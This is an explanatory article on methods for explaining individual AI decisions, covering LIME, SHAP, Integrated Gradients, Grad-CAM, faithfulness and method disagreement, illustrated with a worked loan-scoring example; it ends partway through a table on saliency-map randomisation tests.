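# Explaining individual AI decisions: methods, audit trails and what users want

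## What explaining one decision means

Explainable artificial intelligence is a research field that develops ways to show people why AI systems produce their outputs. These methods are needed because many accurate systems are too complicated for anyone to follow, yet banks, hospitals and courts use them in decisions about people. Some methods describe a whole system, while others explain a single output, such as one refused loan or one diagnosis.

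In the 1970s, some expert systems, which applied rules written by specialists, could already list the rules behind a conclusion. MYCIN, a prototype for diagnosing blood infections, did so for individual patients. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) describes how the rule bases then grew until users could no longer follow them, and how neural networks, which derive their internal rules from data, had raised the same difficulty by 1993. The paper dates the revival of the subject to 2016, when deep learning researchers needed tools for multi-layer networks, the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, and industrial customers wanted explanations for safety-critical products. Many of the best-known methods date from around that time. LIME (2016) fits a simple model around one input, SHAP (2017) uses a formula from game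 theory to divide a prediction among its inputs, and counterfactual explanations (2017) identify changes that would have altered the outcome.

### Local and global explanations

A local explanation describes why a system produced one particular output, while a global explanation describes how the system behaves across all its inputs. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) illustrates the local kind with the question "Why did my loan get rejected?" and the global kind with the equations of an epidemic model, which anyone can use to compute an outbreak for any transition rates.

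A small loan model shows the difference exactly. A lender records three yes/no facts about each applicant: high debt (D), a missed payment (P) and a short credit history (S). Yes counts as 1 and no as 0.

Risk score = 10 + 20D + 10P + 5S + 30DP

The lender declines anyone who scores above 50. The last term adds 30 points only when high debt and a missed payment occur together, an effect statisticians call an interaction. One applicant has all three marks against her and scores 75, so the lender declines her.

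| High debt | Missed payment | Score with long history | Score with short history | Lender's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10 | 15 | Approve |
| No | Yes | 20 | 25 | Approve |
| Yes | No | 30 | 35 | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | 70 | 75 | Decline |

High debt adds 50 points to this applicant's score, which would otherwise be 25. For someone with no missed payment, it adds 20. A single global figure averages these two effects. If half of all applicants have missed a payment, the average effect of high debt is 35 points, but it is not 35 for any individual applicant. If only a tenth have missed a payment, the average is 23, even though the formula is the same.

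Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, express the contrast in terms of probability. The local relevance of a set of a person's inputs is how often the decision stays the same when those inputs are held fixed and the others are redrawn at random. Global relevance is the average of local relevance over all people. Suppose all eight combinations of inputs in the loan model are equally common. For someone without high debt, the debt input alone has a local relevance of 1, because the lender approves whatever the other inputs are. For the applicant with 75 points, its local relevance is 0.5. Its global relevance is 0.75, which again matches neither person's figure. Debt and missed payment together have a local relevance of 1 for everyone.

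*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines a local explanation another way, as a simple model that is accurate near one input. For an applicant with none of the three marks, the formula 10 + 20D + 10P + 5S is exact if "near" means differing from her in at most one input. Applied to the applicant with all three marks, it gives 45, an approval. In its guidance for interface designers, Microsoft lists this as a common pitfall and advises against suggesting that the explanation of one decision might be true of others.

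Methods meant to explain a single decision can also pick up influences from elsewhere in the model. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) analysed the scores that SHAP estimates, using a model made of two formulas and a switch variable that selects between them. Inputs that appeared only in the unselected formula could still receive a score, because the calculation averages over hypothetical cases in which the switch selects that formula. Such a score for one person partly reflects how the model treats other people.

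### Post hoc explanations, interpretable models and faithfulness

A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure after the model has given its output. A lender with a large neural network might run LIME on a refusal. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes this from transparency, where a person understands the mechanism itself. An inherently interpretable model, such as the loan model, is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation directly. Lipton notes that the credit-scoring company FICO gives interpretability as a reason for training its models with logistic regression, which combines weighted inputs into a probability.

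Whether a model is simple enough depends on the criterion. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses criteria that go back to Lipton, including simulatability (a person can work out the output by hand) and decomposability (a person can analyse each component on its own). The loan model is simulatable but not fully decomposable, because anyone who reads the weight of 20 on its own will conclude that high debt subtracts 20 points, which is wrong for everyone with a missed payment. Lipton also points out that a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network, so a model's type doesn't determine whether it is simple enough.

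"Local" and "post hoc" mean different things, though Beaudouin and colleagues treat them as the same. Working through the loan formula for one applicant gives a local explanation without any post hoc procedure. A simple model fitted to thousands of a black box's outputs gives a post hoc explanation that is global.

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what actually determined the output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. "We declined you because your credit history is short" is plausible but unfaithful, because with a long history the applicant would score 70 and the lender would still decline her. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot judge faithfulness, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.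 They also argue that explanations from inherently interpretable models should be tested like any others.

Matching the model's outputs is not enough either. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the program's scores and accused the program of depending on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model with race as an input can reproduce the scores of a program that has no such input. She does not claim to know how COMPAS works, only that ProPublica could not tell from its linear model whether COMPAS depends on race.

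Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a determined critic will always find a counterexample. They would rather ask how faithful a method is and for which inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still adopts this view. Rudin objects that, in practice, if a tenth of a method's explanations are wrong, a person given one cannot tell whether hers is among them. The shortened formula 10 + 20D + 10P + 5S supports her objection. It is exact for six of the eight kinds of applicant and 30 points too low for the other two, who are the only people the lender declines. A degree of faithfulness is useful to an applicant only if someone can establish it for cases like hers.

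An explanation can be faithful and still convey very little. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, start from all the decision functions a system might plausibly contain. A decision rules out the functions that would have decided differently, and its explanation rules out those that would have produced a different explanation. They call the explanation informative only if the remaining functions form a less complex set than before, on a standard measure of complexity from learning theory. Counterfactual explanations fail this test when the function could be any differentiable one, and SHAP fails it on decision trees in general. Both pass under suitable guarantees, such as a limit on how fast the function can change or on how deep the tree can be.

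The loan case illustrates the reason. Suppose the applicant learns only that the lender would have approved her without the missed payment. She can then work out the decision for one other kind of applicant, but not for the remaining six. If the lender also guarantees that no risk factor ever helps an applicant, she can work out the decision for three of those six.

### Four questions about a decision

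People who ask for an explanation may want quite different things, and no single method supplies them all.

| Question | Answer in the loan case | Kind of method |
|---|---|---|
| Why this outcome? | High debt and a missed payment together were enough | Feature attribution, heat maps, sufficient reasons |
| Why not another outcome? | Approved applicants with high debt had no missed payment | Contrastive explanation |
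| What would change it? | Without the high debt the score would be 25 | Counterfactual explanation |
| What was done, and when? | The data, model version and staff actions behind the refusal, with times | Audit trail |

Feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output, and a heat map shows these numbers as colours over an image or text. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) defines a stricter kind of explanation, the sufficient reason, as a set of inputs that, when fixed at the person's own values, guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are. For the applicant with 75 points, the smallest such set is debt and missed payment. The paper proves, under standard assumptions, that for neural networks and decision trees, finding the smallest sufficient set is harder for a single decision than for the whole model, while the reverse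 is true for linear models.

The review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), citing work in philosophy and cognitive science, reports that why-questions always have the form "Why P rather than Q?", even when the speaker leaves Q unstated. Q, called the foil, is the outcome the person expected, and the answer depends on it. If the applicant is comparing herself with a neighbour who also has high debt but got the loan, the answer is her missed payment. If she is comparing herself with a colleague who also missed a payment but got the loan, the answer is her debt.

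Writers often treat contrastive and counterfactual explanations as the same thing, as *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes. A contrastive explanation clarifies the difference between two outcomes, while a counterfactual one gives small changes to the input that would lead to a different outcome. In the loan model both cite the same inputs, so they are easy to confuse. The applicant's missed payment explains why the neighbour got the loan and the applicant did not, but it is useless as advice because the applicant cannot go back and make the payment.

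None of these methods will reveal that a clerk typed another customer's missed payment into her file. The formula would still give 75, and even a perfectly faithful explanation would cite the missed payment. Such errors could be common. Rudin notes that COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, so if people mistype one entry in a hundred, more than half of the surveys will contain at least one error. Finding the error requires a record, made at the time, of who entered what.

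### Who is asking

Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, sort the people who need explanations by their knowledge and goals. Decision subjects, the people a decision is about, typically have little technical or professional knowledge and want to understand or contest the outcome. Professional users, such as bankers and doctors, know the field but not the model, and use the model to help them make a decision. Developers know the model and want to debug it. Auditors know something about both the field and the model, and check for fairness and compliance. Dhar and colleagues recommend counterfactuals for everyone except developers, and attribution scores for developers and auditors. They add that one person can hold several of these roles.

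People in different positions need different things from an explanation of the refused loan. The applicant may never see the system and depends on what the lender tells her. A loan officer who knows that the missed payment was the bank's own mistake needs to see that it accounts for 40 of the 75 points, enough to reverse the decision. A developer will want to know whether the 30-point interaction reflects real defaults or an accident of the training data, and one applicant's explanation isn't enough to tell. An auditor has to compare the applicant's case with others and check that the lender applied the same formula to all of them.

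The right amount of detail in an explanation, like its content, depends on who needs it. Beaudouin and colleagues give the example of a semi-autonomous car that fails to slow for a cyclist. The driver needs to know immediately that the car has not recognised the cyclist, while investigators need a detailed record of the car's decision processes to find out why it did not slow.

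## Scoring how much each input counted

A loan officer who knows that a missed payment was the bank's own mistake needs to see how much it counted in the decision. Feature attribution methods give every input a score for how much it counted. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, run the model on altered versions of a person's data and calculate the scores from the outputs. In their general form they need no access to the model's internals, so anyone who can query the model can use them. But someone has to choose which altered versions to try and how much weight to give each one, and different choices lead to different scores for the same decision.

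### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed explaining one output of a complicated model by fitting a simple model to its behaviour nearby. LIME does this in four steps:

1. Perturb the input. LIME describes the input in parts that a person can understand, such as the words of an email or patches of an image, and makes many copies that lack some of those parts.
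2. Query the model. It runs the model on every copy and records the outputs.
3. Weight the copies. Copies that resemble the original count for more.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to the recorded outputs. Its weights are the explanation.

Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the complicated model, L is the error g makes in reproducing f's outputs near the input x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For weighted sums, the error is

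L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², where πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over the copies z, and z′ lists the parts each copy keeps. D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance. The penalty Ω rules out explanations with more than K parts. LIME selects the K parts with a statistical technique called the lasso and then fits their weights by least squares.

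In the loan case, the applicant with all three marks against her has eight possible versions, including the original. Suppose LIME tries each version once, and each mark removed divides a version's weight by four. The best-fitting sum then gives high debt 44 points, the missed payment 34 and the short history 5. If all eight versions count equally, the figures are 35, 25 and 5. If LIME gives almost all the weight to the nearest versions, they approach 50, 40 and 5. High debt adds 50 points for someone with a missed payment and 20 for anyone else, so its score in a weighted sum falls between the two, at a point that depends on σ.

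Ribeiro and colleagues showed how such scores can expose a bad model. They trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of the test posts correctly. When they ran LIME on one post, the most important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

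Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledged two limits. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, no list of image patches can explain the label, because the tone affects all of them. And if a weighted sum approximates the model poorly even for inputs close to the one being explained, there may be no faithful explanation of this form. They suggested measuring how well the fitted sum reproduces the model's outputs and showing users the result. With the quarter weights, the sum for the loan applicant gives 73.8 instead of 75, which is a good fit for her own case, but she can't judge from it whether σ was a sensible choice.

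### Shapley values and SHAP

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) objected that LIME's weights are a matter of judgment, and used game theory to set them. Their method, SHAP, applies a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing what a group of players earns together. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the model's output as their earnings. Others had already applied Shapley's rule to predictions, but Lundberg and Lee showed that it connects several existing methods, including LIME.

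The calculation needs a value function v(S), which gives the model's output when only the inputs in the set S are known. With n inputs, the score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is what input i adds once the inputs in S are known. A Shapley value is therefore the average amount an input adds over all possible orders.

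The calculation for the loan applicant starts with someone who has no marks and a score of 10, then adds the applicant's marks one at a time, in every possible order. High debt adds 20 points if it comes before the missed payment and 50 if it comes after. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so the Shapley value of high debt is the average, 35. The missed payment adds 10 points if it comes before high debt and 40 if it comes after, so its value is 25. The short history always adds 5. The three values sum to 65, the difference between the applicant's score of 75 and the starting score of 10.

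Lundberg and Lee call this additivity property local accuracy, and others call it completeness. Lundberg and Lee also require that an absent input score zero, and that an input's score not fall when a change to the model makes that input add at least as much as before in every combination. They prove that Shapley values are the only weighted-sum explanations that meet all three requirements. LIME's fitted sum of 73.8 does not satisfy local accuracy.

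The drawback is that an exact calculation needs the value function for every possible set of inputs, and each extra input doubles the number of sets. Three inputs give eight sets, 20 give more than a million, and the 130 factors that COMPAS uses would give a 40-digit number. The simplest shortcut is to draw some of the orders at random and average what each input adds across them.

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, usually needs fewer queries. It fits a weighted sum as LIME does, but a copy that keeps k of the n inputs has the weight

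(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs from n. With these weights, the fit produces Shapley values. The weight is infinite for the full set and the empty set, which forces the sum to match both exactly. It is also symmetrical, so a copy that keeps a single input counts as much as one that lacks a single input. LIME would give the nearly empty copy very little weight. SHAP scores therefore depend on how the model treats cases quite unlike the person's own.

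Other shortcuts use the model's structure. If the model is a weighted sum and its inputs are independent, each Shapley value is the input's weight times the difference between the input's value and its average. For models made of decision trees, the TreeSHAP algorithm uses the branches to compute exact values without going through every set of inputs.

### What the scores compare

Shapley's formula does not define what it means for an input to be unknown. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists three common definitions. The method can replace unknown inputs with those of a single reference case, as in the calculation above. It can replace them with values drawn at random from a population and average the outputs. Or it can average the outputs only over people who share the known inputs. The choice affects every score, as the loan formula shows.

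| Question about the applicant with 75 points | High debt | Missed payment | Short history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do the 65 points between her and someone with no marks divide up? | 35 | 25 | 5 | 65 |
| How far would her score fall without this one mark? | 50 | 40 | 5 | 95 |
| How do the 55 points between her and someone with only a missed payment divide up? | 50 | 0 | 5 | 55 |
| How do the 40 points between her and the average applicant divide up, if all eight kinds are equally common? | 21.25 | 16.25 | 2.5 | 40 |

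All four rows are correct, but they are not interchangeable. The loan officer who wants to correct the bank's mistake needs the 40 points in the second row. Subtracting the missed payment's Shapley value of 25 would give a corrected score of 50, but the formula gives 35. If the lender declined anyone above 45, the officer would wrongly conclude that the applicant would still be declined. The second row adds up to 95 because removing either the debt or the missed payment takes away the same 30 interaction points, so those points count twice.

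The missed payment scores zero in the third row because the applicant and the baseline applicant both have one, not because the lender ignored it. This baseline suits her if she is comparing herself with a colleague who also missed a payment but got the loan. It would be a poor choice for a lender's standard letter, because the letter would leave out an input that was necessary for the refusal.

Software often displays SHAP scores as a waterfall chart, which starts at the baseline output and has one bar for each input. For the first row of the table, the bar for high debt runs from the baseline of 10 to 45, the one for the missed payment from 45 to 70, and the one for the short history from 70 to 75. If an input lowers the score, its bar runs the other way in a different colour. People can easily mistake a bar's length for the effect of changing that input. They can also mistake the point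 where a bar ends for the score of an applicant with only the inputs shown so far. The high debt bar ends at 45, but someone with high debt alone scores 30, and no applicant in this model scores 45. A chart for the same applicant could also start at 20 or 35, so it is of little use unless it states the baseline.

### Where the scores go wrong

Removing or replacing inputs can produce impossible combinations. For example, a method might keep an applicant's 30-year credit history but replace her age with that of a 22-year-old. The model's training data contained no such cases, so its output could be almost anything, yet that output still affects the scores.

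Averaging only over real people who share the known inputs avoids this problem. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in this way, but their general shortcuts assume that the inputs are independent, because the averages are difficult to estimate for every combination. Even when someone can estimate them, correlated inputs cause a different difficulty. Suppose the lender also records whether applicants live in a certain postcode. The formula ignores the postcode, but everyone with high debt lives there and nobody else does. If the three original marks are independent and each affects half of all applicants, the two kinds of average give these scores for the applicant with 75 points:

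| How the method fills in unknown inputs | High debt | Postcode | Missed payment | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws them independently | 21.25 | 0 | 16.25 | 2.5 |
| Averages over people who share the known inputs | 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 2.5 |

In the second row, the postcode, which the formula never uses, scores as much as the debt because knowing the postcode reveals the debt. That could interest an auditor looking for proxies, but it would mislead an applicant who wants to know what the lender's formula used.

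*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves more generally that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete. The proof relies on the fact that equally good models can order the inputs differently. If a lender trains a model twice on data that include both salary and total income, one version may rely mainly on salary and the other on income. A ranking that is faithful to each version would then change after retraining, while one that stayed the same would have to misdescribe one version or leave the two inputs unranked. The result matters for a lender that retrains its model every month, but it doesn't rule out correctly ranking the inputs of one fixed model.

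One remedy is to score groups of inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for separate inputs cannot represent some very simple functions that contain even one group of correlated inputs, but scores for groups can. Grouping would also help in the loan case. Relative to an applicant with no marks against them, high debt and the missed payment together add 60 points, and the short history adds 5. The 30 points that come from the interaction between high debt and the missed payment then don't have to be divided between them.

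Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) argue in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* that the fault lies in using average predictions at all. One of their examples is a model with two yes/no inputs, A and B. If A is yes, the output is 1 whatever B is. If A is no, the output is 1.5 when B is yes and −0.5 when B is no. When both are yes, A alone guarantees the output and changing B has no effect. Yet if all four combinations are equally common, SHAP gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 0.25. Learning that A is yes raises the average prediction from 0.75 to 1 if A is learned first, but lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if B is already known, so A's two contributions cancel out.

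Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but replace the averages with a value function that depends on which inputs guarantee the output. They call the results corrected SHAP scores. In the loan case, one could give a set of inputs the value 1 if it guarantees a refusal and 0 if it doesn't. High debt and the missed payment would then score 0.5 each, and the short history would score 0. These scores help answer an applicant who asks why the lender refused her, but they no longer show how many points each input added.

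Random sampling is another source of error. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to it because distant copies have little weight, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed several sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. In the loan case, the score for high debt will be close to 50 if most copies in a small sample happen to keep the missed payment, and closer to 20 if most lack it. Taking more samples reduces this variation but doesn't help with choosing σ or the baseline.

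### When methods disagree

People who use several methods on one prediction often get conflicting answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and financial companies in the United States. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Twenty-four said that the raw scores of different methods are not comparable, so they compared which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one counted for or against the outcome. One participant had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

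Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures of agreement and used them to compare LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods that use gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as an input increases slightly. The data covered 4,937 criminal defendants scored by COMPAS and 1,000 German loan applicants, as well as news articles and photographs.

For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the seven inputs in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Agreement was worse on the German loan data, which have 20 inputs. On the news articles, the researchers compared the top 11 words from each method, and for most pairs fewer than a tenth of the words had the same position in both lists. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when they scored whole regions of an image (a rank correlation of 0.90), but two of the gradient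 methods had almost no correlation when they scored single pixels (0.001).

Sampling error cannot explain much of this. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the scores stopped changing noticeably. For the COMPAS data, Kernel SHAP evaluated all 128 subsets of the inputs, so its Shapley values were exact.

They then showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and asked which one they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, a third of the reasons they gave for their choice were about the method in general, such as its theory or how recent it was. About another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Among the 14 participants who came across disagreements in their own work, 86% used a personal rule of thumb or had no way to resolve them. That figure is widely quoted, but the sample is so small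 that it is weak evidence about the profession. Krishna and colleagues also cite evidence that a developer can deliberately build a model whose LIME or SHAP scores mislead.

Defenders of these methods reply that the methods should disagree because they measure different things. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two attributions is correct, because each is correct for its own definition of importance. The loan formula supports their argument. If the inputs are treated as varying smoothly between no and yes, the gradients for an applicant with high debt and no other marks are 40 for a missed payment, 20 for high debt and 5 for a short history. A related method multiplies each gradient by the input's value, which gives 20 for high debt and 0 for the other two. The gradients show what would raise her score fastest, and the products show which of her existing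 marks contributed to it. As one would expect, Krishna and colleagues found that the two methods consistently disagreed on the COMPAS data, although they agreed better on the news articles.

This defence does not cover every case. In *Going Beyond Model-Centric XAI towards Human-Centric Explanations*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and Andrienko (2026) examined a model that classifies the movements of fishing vessels with 97% accuracy. According to TreeSHAP, a straight course counted against the label "forward movement", but according to Kernel SHAP, LIME and rules extracted from the model, it counted in favour. TreeSHAP and Kernel SHAP are both supposed to compute SHAP scores, so either they defined an unknown input differently or at least one of them estimated the scores badly. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues found the second result more consistent with how ships move. That makes it more plausible,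 but it doesn't make it more faithful to the model, which may have learned something odd.

Researchers have drawn different lessons from the argument. *XALIGN* (2026) treats disagreement as a source of insight and shows explanations side by side so that users can investigate it. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) accepts that the methods measure different things, but concludes that testing only one method is not enough to call a model's explanations stable. In its comparison, explanation stability varied by 1.3% between methods for one image network but fell by 17.3% for another.

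*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training models so that different methods agree more often. This would spare users some confusion, but agreement between two methods is not evidence that either is faithful. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind the scores. A data scientist could use it to see why two charts differ, but an applicant who receives a single chart would still depend on the lender to choose a definition that fits her question.

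### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Even when people agree on the method and the baseline, the scores may not support the conclusions they draw from them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what a person can infer from the scores about how a model behaves near one input, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower an applicant's risk score.

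Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete (the additivity property described above) and linear. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. The theorem assumes that the inputs can take many values and that the model could be any of a wide range of functions, as is true of most neural networks. Under these conditions, no rule for interpreting the scores can guarantee better results than random guessing at distinguishing between two possibilities for how the model behaves near the input.

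Two models that use only age show why. Suppose both predict a risk of 60 at age 20, the baseline, and 40 at age 45. Any complete method must then give a 45-year-old's age a score of −20 in both models. But at 45, risk could still be falling with age in one model and rising in the other, after reaching its lowest point at 40. The score depends only on the difference in risk between ages 20 and 45, so it doesn't show which way risk is moving at 45. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one for every combination of score and behaviour near the input.

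Users do draw such conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a clinical trial study in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem doesn't apply to the loan formula, because each input has only two values, but the formula illustrates the same mistake. Measured against the baseline applicant with a missed payment, the missed payment scores 0, although removing it would lower the applicant's score by 40 points.

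The theorem describes the worst case, so by itself it does not show that SHAP fails on the models people use. Two further results suggest that the problem is not limited to contrived examples. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a family of very simple curves with a random coefficient, the sign of the score contradicts the true slope in a quarter to a half of cases. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one about credit approval, and used the scores to predict whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all tests. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method beat guessing by much on images.

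Several uses of attribution are still valid. SHAP scores still divide the difference between an output and its baseline as defined, and they correctly describe a model's local behaviour if the model is a weighted sum. The theorem does not cover plain gradients, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove reliable for detecting sensitivity to small enough changes. It also does not imply that methods must disagree with one another, although Sarpong and Commey cite it to support that claim.

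Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. To find out whether an output depends on an input, one can vary that input many times and see whether the output changes. In their example, ten pixels may contain a watermark. If the model's output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 queries will detect more than 90% of the cases where the watermark matters, with no false alarms. The loan formula needs only eight queries, one for each kind of applicant. The lender can run them instantly, but the applicant can't run any unless the lender gives her access to the model.

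## Heat maps over images and text

A 224-by-224-pixel photograph has 50,176 pixels. A list of that many scores would be hard to understand, so heat maps show them as colours. Most heat map methods use a neural network's internal calculations, so unlike LIME and SHAP they need access to the network itself.

### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

The simplest heat map shows each pixel's gradient, which is how fast the score for a label such as "cat" would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. Standard software computes the gradients for all the pixels in one backward pass through the network. Language models represent each word as a list of numbers, so for text the method computes a gradient for each number and combines each word's gradients into one score.

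A gradient measures only the effect of very small changes to an input, so it can miss an input that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x is the only reason the output is 1. Similarly, if a network's score for "cat" has levelled off near its maximum, the pixels that raised it may have gradients close to zero.

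Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline, such as a black image or, for text, a list of zeros in place of each word. It moves from the baseline x′ to the actual input x in a straight line and averages the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here F is the network's output and α is the fraction of the distance covered. The integral is the average gradient for input i, and the first bracket is how far that input moved. Like Shapley values, the scores are complete, meaning they add up to F(x) − F(x′). In practice, 20 to 300 points along the line are enough to approximate the integral.

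The function f = x₁ × x₂ equals 6 at the point (2, 3) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). A fraction α of the way along the straight line from the baseline to the point, the inputs are (2α, 3α). The gradient for x₁ is the current value of x₂, which is 3α and averages 1.5 along the line. Multiplying that average by 2, the distance x₁ moves, gives x₁ a score of 3. The gradient for x₂ is 2α, which averages 1, and x₂ moves a distance of 3, so it also scores 3. The two scores sum to 6, the output. Multiplying each input by its gradient at the end point instead gives 2 × 3 = 6 and 3 × 2 = 6, a total of 12.

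The straight line is one of many possible paths, and other paths can give different scores. If x₁ moves all the way before x₂ starts, the scores are 0 and 6, and in the opposite order they are 6 and 0. Averaging the two orders gives the Shapley values, which here are also 3 and 3. But for a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, the methods disagree at (1, 3), where Integrated Gradients gives 1 and 0 and Shapley's rule gives 0.5 each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result is somewhat subjective. They defended the straight line as the only path that always gives interchangeable inputs equal scores. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they offer new sets of conditions that only Integrated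 Gradients meets. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) is about replacing the straight line.

The baseline matters as much as the path. A black pixel always scores 0 against a black baseline, just as the missed payment did against a baseline applicant who also had one. A heat map of a black cat made with a black baseline will leave out the cat's darkest parts, even if the network relied on them.

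### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, proposed a method that scores regions instead of pixels. It works on convolutional networks, in which each layer has many filters. Each filter responds to one visual pattern and produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly the pattern appears at each place. Filters in later layers respond to more meaningful patterns, such as parts of objects, but the fully connected layers that follow them lose track of position. Grad-CAM therefore uses the last convolutional layer. It has four steps:

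1. Run the network on the image and keep the feature maps Aᵏ of that layer.
2. Compute the gradient of the score yᶜ for the chosen label with respect to every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the gradients over the Z cells of each map. This average is the map's weight, αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
4. Add up the weighted maps, Σₖ αₖAᵏ, and set every negative result to zero.

Suppose a layer has only two filters, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where the filters output 4 and 5 gets 2 − 1 = 1 and is highlighted. A cell where they output 1 and 5 gets 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which is set to 0. This last step removes regions that belong to other objects, but also any evidence against the label.

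The map is coarse because the last layer's grid is coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had 14 × 14 cells, so on an image 224 pixels wide each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels. Software then blends the colours between neighbouring cells, which gives the cloud on the finished map its smooth outline but adds no information about the network.

To check faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images and recorded how much the network's score changed. These changes agreed only weakly with Grad-CAM's scores, with a rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, did worse, at 0.168.

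### The randomisation tests

Guided Backpropagation produces sharp, detailed heat maps, which people tend to find convincing. An edge detector, a program that marks abrupt changes in brightness, can produce similar images without a neural network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noticed the resemblance and devised two tests of whether a heat map depends on what a network has learned.

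In one test, they replaced the learned weights of an image network, Inception v3, with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back in 17 stages until no learned weights were left. In the other test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained smaller networks until these had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. Such a network can only guess on new images. If a heat map explains what a network has learned, it should look very different after either change.

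| Method | What happened to the maps |
|---|---|
| Gradients, Grad-CAM | Changed substantially in both tests |
| Guided Backpropagation, and its product with Grad-CAM | Barely changed when the weights were random |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Signs changed, but the object's shape stayed visible |

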